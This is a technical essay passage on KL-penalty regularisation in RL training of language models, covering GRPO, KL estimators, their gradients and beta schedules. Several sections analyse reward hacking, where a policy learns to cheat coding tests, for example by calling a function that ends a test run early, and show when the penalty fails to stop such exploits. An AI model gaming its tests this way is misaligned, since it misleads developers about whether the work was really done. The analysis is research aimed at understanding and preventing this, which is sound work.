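The optimum has the same form as a posterior in Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the strength of the evidence; multiplying them and renormalising gives the optimum. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β at 1, the optimum is the distribution that results from sampling from the reference and discarding each text with the probability that it is offensive. With β at 0.04, it is as if each text had to pass 25 independent checks of this kind. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also links a stronger penalty to a smaller update.

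Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty is needed. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, even if the reward is perfect and many other responses are nearly as good. They argue that the penalty preserves the variety of the original model. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) qualify this by showing that the optimum itself tends to concentrate when β is small or when several answers earn the same reward. This follows from the ratio formula. If two correct methods earn the same reward and one is 100 times as common in the reference, it stays 100 times as common in the optimum. If β is 0.04, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two methods by about 12.

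The Bayesian reading also separates two ways training can fail: the target distribution may be wrong, or training may not get close to it. Reward hacking can be a failure of the first kind. If a test suite accepts a cheating program, the pass counts as evidence for that program, and better optimisation only brings the policy closer to the wrong target. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on choosing β.

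### An easy problem and a hard one

Suppose the reference model solves an easy coding problem honestly in 20% of its responses, cheats the tests in 0.01%, and fails in the rest. On a hard problem, it solves honestly once in a million responses and cheats once in a thousand. Passing the tests earns 1 and failing earns 0. The table gives the optimal policy at β = 0.04, first with equal rewards for honest and cheating programs, then with an extra 0.2 for cheating, as could happen if the reward also included a score for short code.

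| Problem and behaviour | Reference | Optimum, equal rewards | Optimum, cheating earns 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy, honest | 20% | 99.95% | 93.1% |
| Easy, cheating | 0.01% | 0.05% | 6.9% |
| Hard, honest | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.0007% |
| Hard, cheating | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.999% |

Failing programs almost disappear in every case. On the easy problem with equal rewards, honest programs remain 2,000 times as common as cheating ones. Cheating becomes five times as frequent, but only because all passing programs do. On the hard problem, also with equal rewards, cheating programs are still 1,000 times as common as honest ones.

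No value of β changes those odds. A larger β makes failing programs more common, but 99.9% of the programs that pass still cheat. When rewards are equal, protection against cheating therefore depends on the reference model giving honest solutions a higher probability than cheating ones, which it doesn't do on the hard problem.

The value of β matters when cheating earns a higher reward than honest programs. An extra reward of 0.2 multiplies the relative odds of cheating by exp(0.2/β), which is 148 at β = 0.04 and about 7 × 10⁸⁶ at β = 0.001. Honest programs remain more common than cheating ones as long as the extra reward is less than β × ln(honest probability / cheating probability), where both probabilities come from the reference model. On the easy problem with β = 0.04, this limit is 0.04 × ln 2,000, or about 0.30. If the extra reward is 0.2, cheating becomes more common once β falls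 below 0.026.

The KL penalty therefore protects against reward hacking when the reference model is already much more likely to solve the task as intended than to use the exploit, and the exploit's reward is at most slightly higher. It cannot protect against an exploit that is the reference model's most likely way of getting the reward.

### The strength at which an exploit breaks even

How large would β have to be to make an exploit unprofitable where nothing else works? Suppose a behaviour has probability p under the reference and earns 1, while everything else earns 0. If the policy moves all its probability to that behaviour, each response it gives becomes 1/p times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is ln(1/p). The move earns 1 and costs β × ln(1/p), while staying at the reference earns only p, which is close to zero for a rare behaviour. The two options break even at about

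β = 1 / ln(1/p)

The optimum shifts gradually from one to the other as the penalty strength changes. At the break-even strength, exp(1/β) equals 1/p, which exactly offsets the behaviour's rarity, so the behaviour appears in about half of the optimal policy's responses.

| Probability under the reference | Break-even β |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 0.072 |
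| 1 in a billion | 0.048 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.036 |

Because the penalty depends on the logarithm of probability, an exploit's rarity offers little protection. Making an exploit a thousand times rarer, from one in a thousand to one in a million, only halves the β needed to suppress it. At β = 0.04, the break-even probability is about 1 in 72 billion. A pass through DeepSeekMath's 144,000 questions with 64 responses each would produce about nine million responses, so an exploit rare enough for the penalty to stop would probably never appear.

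Raising β also suppresses the learning of correct solutions, because the penalty applies to rare correct solutions just as it does to rare exploits. Holding the one-in-a-thousand exploit to 1% of responses on the hard problem requires a β of about 0.43. At that strength, the optimal policy's success rate is only 72% on a problem where the initial rate was 20%, and only 9% on one where it was 1%.

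*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports a trade-off of this kind in real training runs. The experiments compared the penalty with rehearsal of verified solutions found earlier in training. They used Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and β between 0.001 and 0.3. On a task called PantryPlan, the penalty at β = 0.3 kept the diversity of solutions near its initial level, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time, against 79.7% with rehearsal. On another task, MathIR, this success rate was 20.7% with the penalty and 81.6% with rehearsal. The break-even probability at β = 0.3 is about 3.6%, so the poor result on MathIR would make sense if the initial model rarely solved those problems.

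The KL penalty for an exploit also depends on how much text it changes. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes this point about training without known answers, where the reward goes to responses that agree with the group's most common answer. The policy can earn this reward by always giving the same final answer, without changing its reasoning. Suppose the answer has three tokens, each with a reference probability of 10%. Making them certain adds 6.9 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 0.28 at β = 0.04. Changing 200 reasoning tokens so that each becomes 1.5 times as likely adds 81 nats, a penalty of 3.2. The penalty thus favours short exploits over extensive changes in reasoning, including useful ones.

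### Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the penalty

The calculations so far use raw rewards. GRPO divides them by the group's standard deviation σ before setting them against the penalty. Maximising

average reward / σ − β × KL

is the same as maximising

average reward − βσ × KL

so the effective strength of the penalty is βσ, as Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* It differs from prompt to prompt, even though the developer sets a single β. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a success rate p, σ is √(p(1 − p)):

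| Success rate | σ | Effective strength at β = 0.04 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.40 | 0.016 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.03 | 0.001 |

The penalty is weakest where success is very rare, which is also where an exploit is most likely to be the only behaviour that earns a reward.

Dividing by σ also changes the result for the easy problem. At the start of training σ is 0.4, so the extra 0.2 reward for cheating multiplies its odds by exp(0.2/0.016), about 270,000, instead of 148. If σ stayed at that value, cheating would account for 99.3% of the optimal policy's responses instead of 6.9%.

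The standard deviation of rewards within a group, σ, falls as failures disappear. Once only honest and cheating programs remain, dividing by σ cancels out the size of the gap between their rewards, so an extra 0.002 favours cheating as strongly as an extra 0.2 does. Dr. GRPO avoids this by not dividing by σ.

### Fixed points of GRPO

Because σ depends on the policy, applying the exponential formula once is not enough. The optimal policy for the current σ has a different success rate, and therefore a different σ, which changes the optimum again. The natural end point is a fixed point, a policy that is optimal for the advantages calculated from its own responses.

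*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses this process for rewards of 0 or 1, very large groups and no clipping. In each round, the new odds of success are the reference's odds multiplied by exp(1/(βσ)), with σ taken from the previous round. If the reference succeeds 20% of the time and β is 1, the success rate rises to 75% in the first round and then settles at 68%. Under the plain objective, which does not divide by σ, it would stop at 40%. Mroueh proves that every fixed point has a higher success rate than the reference if the reference sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

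A success rate of 100% is also almost always a fixed point. As failures become rare, σ approaches zero, and so does the penalty's effective strength. In the example with β = 1, the success rate would continue to 100% if it passed about 94%. The same mathematics applies if "success" means passing the tests through an exploit, in which case the exploit becomes harder to remove as it becomes more common.

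Vojnovic and Yun study the penalty as Shao and colleagues published it. GRPO estimates the KL divergence by averaging π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1 over sampled responses. The average has the right value, but its gradient is that of the forward KL (which Vojnovic and Yun call the reverse KL). Let u be the factor by which a response has become more likely than it was under the reference. A true reverse-KL penalty resists further growth in proportion to log u, whereas GRPO's resists in proportion to 1 − 1/u. A fixed point balances this resistance against the response's average advantage A:

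True reverse KL: β × log u = A + constant, so u is proportional to exp(A/β)

GRPO as published: β × (1 − 1/u) = A, so u = 1 / (1 − A/β)

The published penalty resists an increase in a response's probability with a strength of at most β, however unlikely the response was at the start. A response with an advantage larger than β therefore keeps becoming more likely until it is so common that its advantage over the group's mean falls below β. The published penalty resists decreases more strongly than the true reverse KL does. At β = 0.04, a response with an advantage of −1 keeps 1/26 of its reference probability under the published penalty, while the true reverse KL's exponential factor, exp(A/β), would cut it to about one part in 72 billion. The published penalty therefore preserves old behaviour better than the true reverse KL but does less to prevent new behaviour.

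For two possible answers and very large groups, Vojnovic and Yun's fixed point satisfies

β × (p − q) = √(p(1 − p))

where q is the reference's probability for the better-scoring answer and p is its probability at the fixed point. When q is close to zero, this gives p = 1/(1 + β²), and p is never lower than that for any positive q. At β = 0.04 the better-scoring answer gets at least 99.8% of responses, whether it started at one in ten or one in a trillion. Holding a very rare exploit to 1% would take a β of about 10. With groups of two, the guaranteed share is 1 − β, or 96%, if one answer always scores higher.

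The next table compares success rates under the plain objective and the two versions of GRPO. When there are several fixed points, it shows the one that small training steps would reach starting from the reference model.

| Reference success rate | β | Plain objective | GRPO with true reverse KL | GRPO as published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1 | 40% | 68% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.3% | 6% | 50% |
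| 20% | 0.04 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

In the second row, Mroueh's process would reach 100%, because it solves each round completely and the tiny initial σ makes the first jump large enough to skip the fixed point at 6%.

At the penalty strength DeepSeekMath used, the differences hardly matter, because the rewarded behaviour becomes dominant under all three. The differences also shrink when an exploit is spread over many tokens, because GRPO applies the penalty token by token, whereas Vojnovic and Yun treat a response as a single choice. If each token becomes 1.5 times as likely, log u is 0.41 and 1 − 1/u is 0.33, so the two are close. If the choice between honesty and cheating depends on a single token whose probability rises from 0.1% to nearly 100%, the values are 6.9 and 1.

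### What a finite training run reaches

Real runs can stop far short of these end points. Mroueh trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with β = 0.1 and groups of 16. At that β, the theory predicts a success rate of nearly 100% on any question that the model initially solved even once in a thousand attempts, but the average success rate on test questions rose only from 21% to 37.5%. Some of the shortfall is unsurprising because the theory describes training prompts, and the test questions were new. The success rate hardly changed on questions that the model had never solved in the initial samples.

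Limiting the length of training can act like a penalty. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised update that multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × advantage), where η is the step size. If the advantages are not divided by σ, n of these steps without a penalty produce exactly the reweighted reference for β = 1/(nη), so training longer is equivalent to lowering β. On the hard problem, cheating makes up half of all responses when nη reaches 6.9. A penalty of β = 0.04 corresponds to stopping at nη = 25, well past that point.

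Ordinary GRPO updates do not treat equally rewarded behaviours as this ideal does. Rad and colleagues model each prompt as a choice among a few recurring types of solution. They find that without a penalty, the correct type most common at the start eventually displaces the other correct ones, because training samples it more often and so reinforces it faster. The 2,000 to 1 advantage of honest programs on the easy problem would therefore grow instead of staying constant, and dropping the penalty would make cheating rarer there. On the hard problem, the cheating programs would displace the last honest ones. Their model leaves out the weights that prompts share, so it can't be used to predict whether a habit of cheating learned on hard problems would spread to easy ones.

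In the same model, a behaviour that starts with zero probability never appears. A language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability, so the practical limit is whether a behaviour is ever sampled in a group. With 64 responses per group, the cheating program on the hard problem appears in about 6% of groups and the honest program in about 0.006%.

Chance also affects the outcome, because a finite group of samples only roughly reflects the policy's probabilities. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift in a small population, and the random variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√G, where G is the group size. If an honest method and an exploit start out about equally common and earn the same reward, chance in the first few batches may decide which takes over.

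## Estimating the penalty and placing it in the loss

GRPO's published penalty has the value of a reverse KL but the gradient of a forward KL, and this mismatch produced the unusual fixed points that Vojnovic and Yun found. The mismatch comes from how the training code estimates the divergence and whether it puts the estimate in the reward or the loss.

### Why training code estimates the divergence

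The exact reverse KL is an average over every response the policy could give. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations of 24 tokens, too many for any computer to sum over. Training code instead estimates the KL by averaging over the responses it has already sampled.

The KL divergence at each position in a sampled response can be computed exactly by summing over the vocabulary, but this takes a lot of memory. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, one DeepSeekMath group (64 responses of 1,024 tokens) would require 3.3 billion probabilities per model, compared with about 65,500 for the sampled tokens alone. The plain sampled estimate is noisy and can even be negative, so *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes an estimator that replaces part of the sampling with exact averaging.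 Most training code still keeps only the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens.

### Three formulas for the same quantity

Let u again be the policy's probability divided by the reference's, this time for a single sampled token. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three formulas:

k1 = log u

k2 = ½ × (log u)²

k3 = log u + 1/u − 1

The average of k1 over the policy's samples is the KL divergence by definition, but k1 is negative for every token that has become less likely. k2 is never negative, and its average is close to the KL divergence when the two models are similar. k3 adds 1/u − 1 to k1. This term averages zero over the policy's samples, because Σ π_θ × (π_ref/π_θ) = Σ π_ref = 1, so the average of k3 is still the KL divergence. k3 is also never negative, because log(1/u) never exceeds 1/u − 1.

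In the earlier example of a prompt with two possible responses, the reference gives each 50%, and the policy gives A 90% and B 10%. The true reverse KL is 0.37 nats.

| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value when the policy samples A | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Value when the policy samples B | −1.61 | 1.30 | 2.39 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Standard deviation | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

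Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions with equal variance. When the true divergence was 0.005 nats, k1 had a standard deviation 20 times the true value, while k2 and k3 each had one of only 1.42 times. When the true divergence was 0.5 nats, the ratios were 2 for k1, 1.73 for k2 and 1.7 for k3, and k2 was 25% too high on average. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better.

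That conclusion depends on the curves having equal widths. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the Dr. GRPO group) sampled from a curve one fifth as wide as the reference. In four runs of 10,000 samples, the standard deviation of k1 stayed near 0.7, while that of k3 ranged from 1.5 to 26.7. The true variance of k3 is infinite in this case. k3 averaged between 0.66 and 0.98, below the true divergence of 1.13.

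This case matters because reinforcement learning usually narrows a policy. If the policy in the two-response example later gives B a probability of only 0.1%, k3 is 0.19 when the policy samples A and 493 when it samples B. The true divergence is 0.69 nats, and 72% of it comes from the samples of B, so a batch without any B would give an estimate of 0.19.

### In the reward or in the loss

PPO code for language models usually subtracts β × k from the reward. The estimate is then just a number, and it scales the gradient of the log-probability as any other reward does. GRPO leaves the reward alone and adds β × k to the loss (the quantity that training minimises), so the software differentiates the formula itself. By the product rule, the gradient of the average of k has two parts:

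∇ E[k] = E[ k × ∇ log π_θ ] + E[ ∇k ]

Code that puts the penalty in the reward uses only the k × ∇ log π_θ part of the gradient, while code that puts it in the loss uses only the ∇k part. The gradient of the true reverse KL is E[ log u × ∇ log π_θ ], so the correct weight on ∇ log π_θ is log u. A positive weight makes the token less likely, because training subtracts the penalty.

| Formula | Weight if placed in the reward | Weight if placed in the loss |
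| --- | --- | --- |
| k1 | log u (correct) | 1 |
| k2 | ½ × (log u)² | log u (correct) |
| k3 | log u + 1/u − 1 | 1 − 1/u |

With k1 in the loss, every token gets a weight of 1, regardless of the probability the reference model assigns it. Like a constant baseline, this has no effect on average. So although k1 is an unbiased estimate of the divergence, using it as a penalty in the loss adds noise without limiting drift. k2 is a biased estimate, but Liu and colleagues prove that its gradient in the loss equals that of the reverse KL when the samples come from the current policy.

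k3 in the reward is worse than useless in the two-response example. Training has already cut B from 50% to 10%, and k3 charges B 2.39 and A only 0.14. Subtracting these charges from the rewards makes B rarer still, so the penalty drives the policy away from the reference.

GRPO places k3 in the loss, with the weight 1 − 1/u. The 1 averages out as before, which leaves

E_π_θ[ −(π_ref/π_θ) × ∇ log π_θ ] = −E_π_ref[ ∇ log π_θ ] = ∇ D_KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

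This is the gradient of the forward KL for the next token. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) add that the policy still generates the preceding text, so the result is not the gradient of the forward KL between whole responses.

### Tokens that training has made much more likely

Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.001, so their ratio u is 500. The correct weight is log 500, or about 6.2, but k3's weight in the loss is 1 − 1/500, or 0.998. At β = 0.04, the penalty therefore pushes the token's probability down with a strength of about 0.04 instead of 0.25.

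| u (policy probability / reference probability) | Correct weight, log u | k3 in the loss, 1 − 1/u |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | −999 |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −9 |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 6.2 | 0.998 |

Under k3, the gradient opposing a token's rise reaches 90% of its maximum once the token is ten times as likely as under the reference model. The published penalty therefore does little against exploits that depend on a few once-rare tokens, such as the name of a function that ends a test run early. The value of k3 keeps rising for such a token (it is 5.2 at u = 500), so a logged KL curve can show drift that the gradient barely opposes.

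The imbalance reverses for tokens that have become rarer. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.0005, its weight is −999 instead of −6.9. The policy samples that token only once in 2,000 draws, so the average pull is moderate, but it comes from rare, large updates. Liu and colleagues mention a bounded alternative, used for the MiniMax-01 model, whose weight is π_θ − π_ref and so always lies between −1 and 1.

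### Charging a token for the text that follows it

The weight log u is exact if u compares the probabilities of whole responses. Most code computes u for each token separately, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the penalty's placement then makes a further difference. An early token affects which text follows and therefore how much divergence the later tokens add, so the correct weight for a token is the sum of log u over that token and all later ones. A penalty in the loss uses only the token's own term, even if every sample is fresh.

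For example, a token with a log u of 0.1 may open a passage of 50 tokens with a log u of 0.4 each. Its correct weight is 0.1 + 50 × 0.4 = 20.1, but with k2 in the loss it is only 0.1. The later tokens still get their own penalties, which pull each of them back towards what the reference would write next, but the choice that led to them is barely penalized. If that choice was to write a cheating program instead of an honest one, the penalty falls mostly on the tokens that carry out the choice, when it should fall mostly on the token that made it.

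k1 in the reward includes the later terms, but GRPO's normalisation gets in the way. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct, four with a divergence of 10 nats and four with 12. At β = 0.001 the penalised rewards are 0.990 and 0.988, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that gap into advantages of +1 and −1. Yao and colleagues instead compute the advantages from the plain rewards and subtract β times the sum of later log-ratios afterwards. In their main experiment, on mathematics with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this improved pass@16 and kept the policy closer to the reference than penalties in the loss did.

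### Samples from an older policy

All these averages assume that the current policy generated the samples. This was true in DeepSeekMath because there was only one update per batch. In *DeepSeek-R1*, each round of sampling produced 8,192 responses, split into 16 mini-batches, so by the last mini-batch the policy had been updated 15 times since sampling. Differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model add to the mismatch.

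GRPO uses the ratio ρ = π_θ/π_old to correct its reward term for sampling from the old policy, but it doesn't correct its KL term, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. In an exaggerated version of the two-response example, the samples come from a policy that gave A and B 50% each, while the current policy gives them 90% and 10%. The plain average of k3 is 1.27 nats, more than three times the true value of 0.37. Multiplying each k3 value by ρ, which is 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, before averaging gives the true value.

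*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a later DeepSeek model, adopts the same correction and puts ρ × k3 in the loss. This changes more than the sampling weights. Because ρ contains π_θ, the software differentiates it too:

∇(ρ × k3) = ρ × (k3 + 1 − 1/u) × ∇ log π_θ = ρ × log u × ∇ log π_θ

The terms in 1/u cancel, leaving the correct weight for a single token. Even with fresh samples, where ρ equals 1, multiplying by ρ raises the weight of the token in the earlier example from 0.998 to 6.2, as long as the code lets the gradient flow through ρ. If the code treats ρ as a constant, the weight stays at ρ × (1 − 1/u).

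DeepSeek says it made the correction for the opposite case, where the current policy gives a token far less probability than the reference does. Suppose the sampling policy and the reference both give a token probability 0.5, so it appears in half of the samples, and the current policy gives it 0.005. The uncorrected weight is −99, while the corrected weight is 0.01 × log 0.01, or about −0.05. *DeepSeek-V3.2* says such unbounded weights make updates noisy, which gradually degrades the samples and destabilises training.

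Even the corrected version is not exact. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that an unbiased correction needs the product of the ratios of all tokens up to the current one, whereas GRPO, like PPO, uses only the current token's ratio. The product is rarely practical because it can grow very large. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000.

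It is hard to tell how much the missing weight hurts performance in practice. In tests by Zhang and colleagues with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one of their corrected methods reached 52.1% on AIME 2025, against 47.4% for DAPO and 40.6% for GRPO. But the gain can't be credited to the weight alone, because their method also differed from GRPO in its clipping and in how it filtered prompts, and it measured divergence from a periodically updated copy of the policy instead of a fixed reference.

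### Training runs that compare the arrangements

Shah and colleagues isolated the effects of the estimator and its placement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training questions, using fresh samples, five responses per prompt, and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Arrangement | Average gradient, compared with the reverse KL of whole responses | Behaviour in training |
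| --- | --- | --- |
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Wrong | Stable |

Of the two stable arrangements, k1 in the reward scored higher throughout. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage over k3 in the loss was:

| Model | Mathematics | College physics, chemistry and biology |
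| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

In a test with Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.1, the researchers put k3 in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both parts of the product rule and so gives the correct gradient. This arrangement also beat k3 in the loss alone and was the best one on the science questions. That strengthens the case that the gradient matters, rather than some peculiarity of k1.

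The reason for the gap is less clear. Shah and colleagues measured lower entropy (less varied output) with k1 in the reward and a smaller forward KL with k3 in the loss, but they say these measurements do not directly explain the scores. They evaluated responses sampled at a temperature of 1, where a more concentrated policy often has a higher average accuracy, so part of the gain may come from this concentration.

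The recommendation also does not carry over directly to original GRPO. These runs used RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation and so does not turn tiny penalties into large advantages.

Shah and colleagues also tested stale samples, which arise in asynchronous training because generation runs alongside the updates and lags behind them. They trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a number puzzle, at three levels of staleness, with β at only 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty and stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, so even a biased penalty can help when the samples are old.

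Liu and colleagues compared the formulas within GRPO, always in the loss and with fresh samples. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on 7,300 mathematics prompts, with β at 0.5. The average scores for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Penalty | Mathematics | General reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| None | 41.4% | 54.1% |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8% | 51.5% |
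| k2 in the loss | 29.6% | 24.5% |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4% | 25.5% |

k1 in the loss behaved much like no penalty, as the derivation predicts, although late in training the 7-billion-parameter model suddenly drifted further from the reference with it than without it. k2 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did and made the rewards less variable. Both scored far below the run without a penalty, on general reasoning as well as mathematics. The penalty did not protect general ability here, because most of that ability appeared during the training that the penalty was holding back.

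The formula with the correct gradient does better in one study and slightly worse in the other, but Liu and colleagues used a β ten times larger than the 0.05 in the Shah comparison. At the larger value, a more effective penalty mostly means less learning. k2 in the loss also lacks the terms for later tokens that k1 in the reward includes.

The experiments are strong evidence against using k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. The preference for k1 in the reward over k3 in the loss rests on one group's runs with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Neither study used a reward with a known loophole, so the claim that the correct weight restrains exploits better is still a prediction from the algebra.

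### Does a penalty in the reward discourage long responses?

*DeepSeek-R1* gives a reason for keeping the penalty out of the reward. PPO maximises the total reward over a response, so per-token penalties add up and longer responses incur a larger total penalty. This could stop a model from learning to reason at length.

The worry is justified at some values of β. If each token adds 0.01 nats, a response of 1,000 tokens has a divergence of 10 nats and one of 30,000 tokens has 300. At β = 0.04, the penalties are 0.4 and 12, so the long response loses far more than the 1 point it earns for a correct answer. At β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.3, so the long response is still at a disadvantage, but a correct answer outweighs its penalty.

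The penalty depends on divergence, not length, so extra tokens add nothing on average if the reference model would have written them with the same probability. DeepSeek wants to avoid summing the penalty over later tokens, while Yao and colleagues want to restore that sum. A penalty that ignores later tokens leaves the model as free to start a long exploit as a long chain of reasoning.

The experiments do not show which effect is larger. Shah and colleagues found that putting k1 in the reward worked better, but their mathematics responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, while R1-Zero's limit was 32,768 and later 65,536. The length argument matters little for short responses. For very long ones, it is a good reason to use a small β or keep the penalty in the loss, although the penalty then has little effect on the decisive token in a response.

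### What a run should record

A value of β means little without the formula and the placement. The same 0.04 can push a token down with a strength of 0.25 or 0.04, or with no average effect at all. A run should therefore record:

- The formula, whether the code puts it in the reward or the loss, and whether it enters before or after the division by the standard deviation. Shah and colleagues list the relevant switches for three training libraries, where a single flag moves the penalty from one place to the other.
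- Whether the KL term includes ρ, and whether the gradient flows through it.
- Three log-probabilities for every sampled token: from the software that generated it, from the current policy and from the reference. All the estimates can be recomputed from these.
- The divergence per token and per response, measured on fresh samples. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation of a ready-made k3 function, specifies that the result is unbiased only for tokens drawn from the distribution being scored. On other tokens it is still non-negative, and so looks plausible, but it estimates neither KL divergence.
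- The averages of both k1 and k3. They differ by the average of 1/u − 1, which should be close to zero. A persistent gap points to stale samples, a sampler that cuts off unlikely tokens, or rare tokens missing from the batch.
- The largest values of u and the tokens where they occur. Lambert notes that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model, but an exploit that changes three tokens in a thousand barely moves the average.

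## Setting the strength of the penalty and renewing the reference model

A developer who keeps the KL penalty has to choose its strength, β, and the reference model it measures drift from. Either can stay fixed or change during the run.

### Fixing β or fixing the drift

The simplest choice is a constant β. Ziegler and colleagues found a drawback: runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore picked a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust β:

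error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, cut off at −0.2 and +0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose the target KL is 10 nats, the policy's KL has reached 15, and β is 0.04. The error is 0.5, which the cut-off reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.0408. If the KL stays too high, β doubles after 35 such steps. The cut-off prevents a single noisy estimate from changing β by much.

A fixed β sets the penalty per unit of KL divergence and lets the divergence vary. A controller instead adjusts β to keep the divergence near a target, which makes β worth monitoring. If β keeps rising, the reward is pushing the policy away from the reference harder than before. One possible cause is a newly discovered exploit, although an exploit confined to a few tokens would barely affect β.

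A slow controller can also overshoot. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes PPO runs with an adaptive β that started at 0.05. The reward rose, then fell midway through training because the policy had drifted so far that the KL term outweighed the reward.

*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) uses a faster rule to train Llama 3.2 models with GRPO. The rule multiplies β by 1.5 when the KL is more than 20% above a target of 0.03, and divides it by 1.5 when the KL is more than 20% below. It keeps β between 0.02 and 0.15, a range β can cross in five steps. Once β reaches 0.15, the rule can't raise it further, so the KL can stay above the target.

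Most developers have gone back to a constant KL coefficient. Lambert notes that the training library TRL has deleted its adaptive controller and that open-instruct uses a fixed value of 0.05.

### Tying β to accuracy or to time

Lin, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO*, make β depend on how well the model is doing. They argue that a model which fails most problems gains little from staying near the reference, while one that succeeds has something to preserve. For each batch, they set

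β = 0.02 × (1 + tanh(accuracy)) / 2

This gives 0.010 when every response fails, 0.0146 at 50% accuracy and 0.0176 when every response succeeds.

*EXPO* raised the average share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 74.0% to 76.7%, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on six mathematics benchmarks. Most of the gain came from a second component, which samples problems of medium difficulty more often and added 2.25 points by itself. The adaptive β added 1.12 points by itself, but only 0.41 when added to the sampling.

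Even the 1.12 points are weak evidence. They come from solving three more of the 30 problems on AIME 2025, and the adaptive β scored below plain GRPO on three of the other benchmarks. The baseline also used a constant β of 0.02, which is higher than any value the formula can produce, so a constant β of about 0.014 might have done just as well.

The formula adjusts the penalty in the wrong direction for preventing reward hacking. It weakens the penalty on batches where the model mostly fails, which is where GRPO reinforces a rare exploit most strongly. If the exploit then spreads, the checker counts it as success and β rises, but never above 0.0176.

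*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, instead lowers β over time, from 0.005 to 0.001 after 40 steps and to zero after 80. This schedule improved accuracy by about 2% over no penalty and preserved entropy about twice as long, but the comparison doesn't show that lowering β beats leaving it at 0.001. *EXPO* tends to strengthen the penalty over a run, because accuracy normally rises during training, while *ReToolSQL* removes it. Both report gains, which suggests that having a mild penalty early on matters more than whether it later rises or falls.

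### Penalising only suspicious samples

Most samples in a batch don't exploit the reward, and a uniform penalty slows learning on all of them. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty selectively when training image generators. It ranks each image against the rest of its batch, separately by the reward used for training and by each of two other reward models. An image that beats 90% of the batch on the training reward, but only 20% on average on the other two, has a gap of 0.7. The KL penalty applies only to the images with the largest gaps, about 10% of the batch.

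*GARDO* also replaces the reference with the current policy whenever the KL passes a threshold, or after 100 updates at the latest. A third component gives extra weight to good images that look different from the others in their group.

The next table gives results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval, a test of whether an image contains the right objects in the right number and position. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

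| Method | GenEval (trained) | HPSv3 (not trained) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 on every image, no division by the standard deviation | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| *GARDO* without the diversity component | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| *GARDO* | 0.95 | 9.27 |

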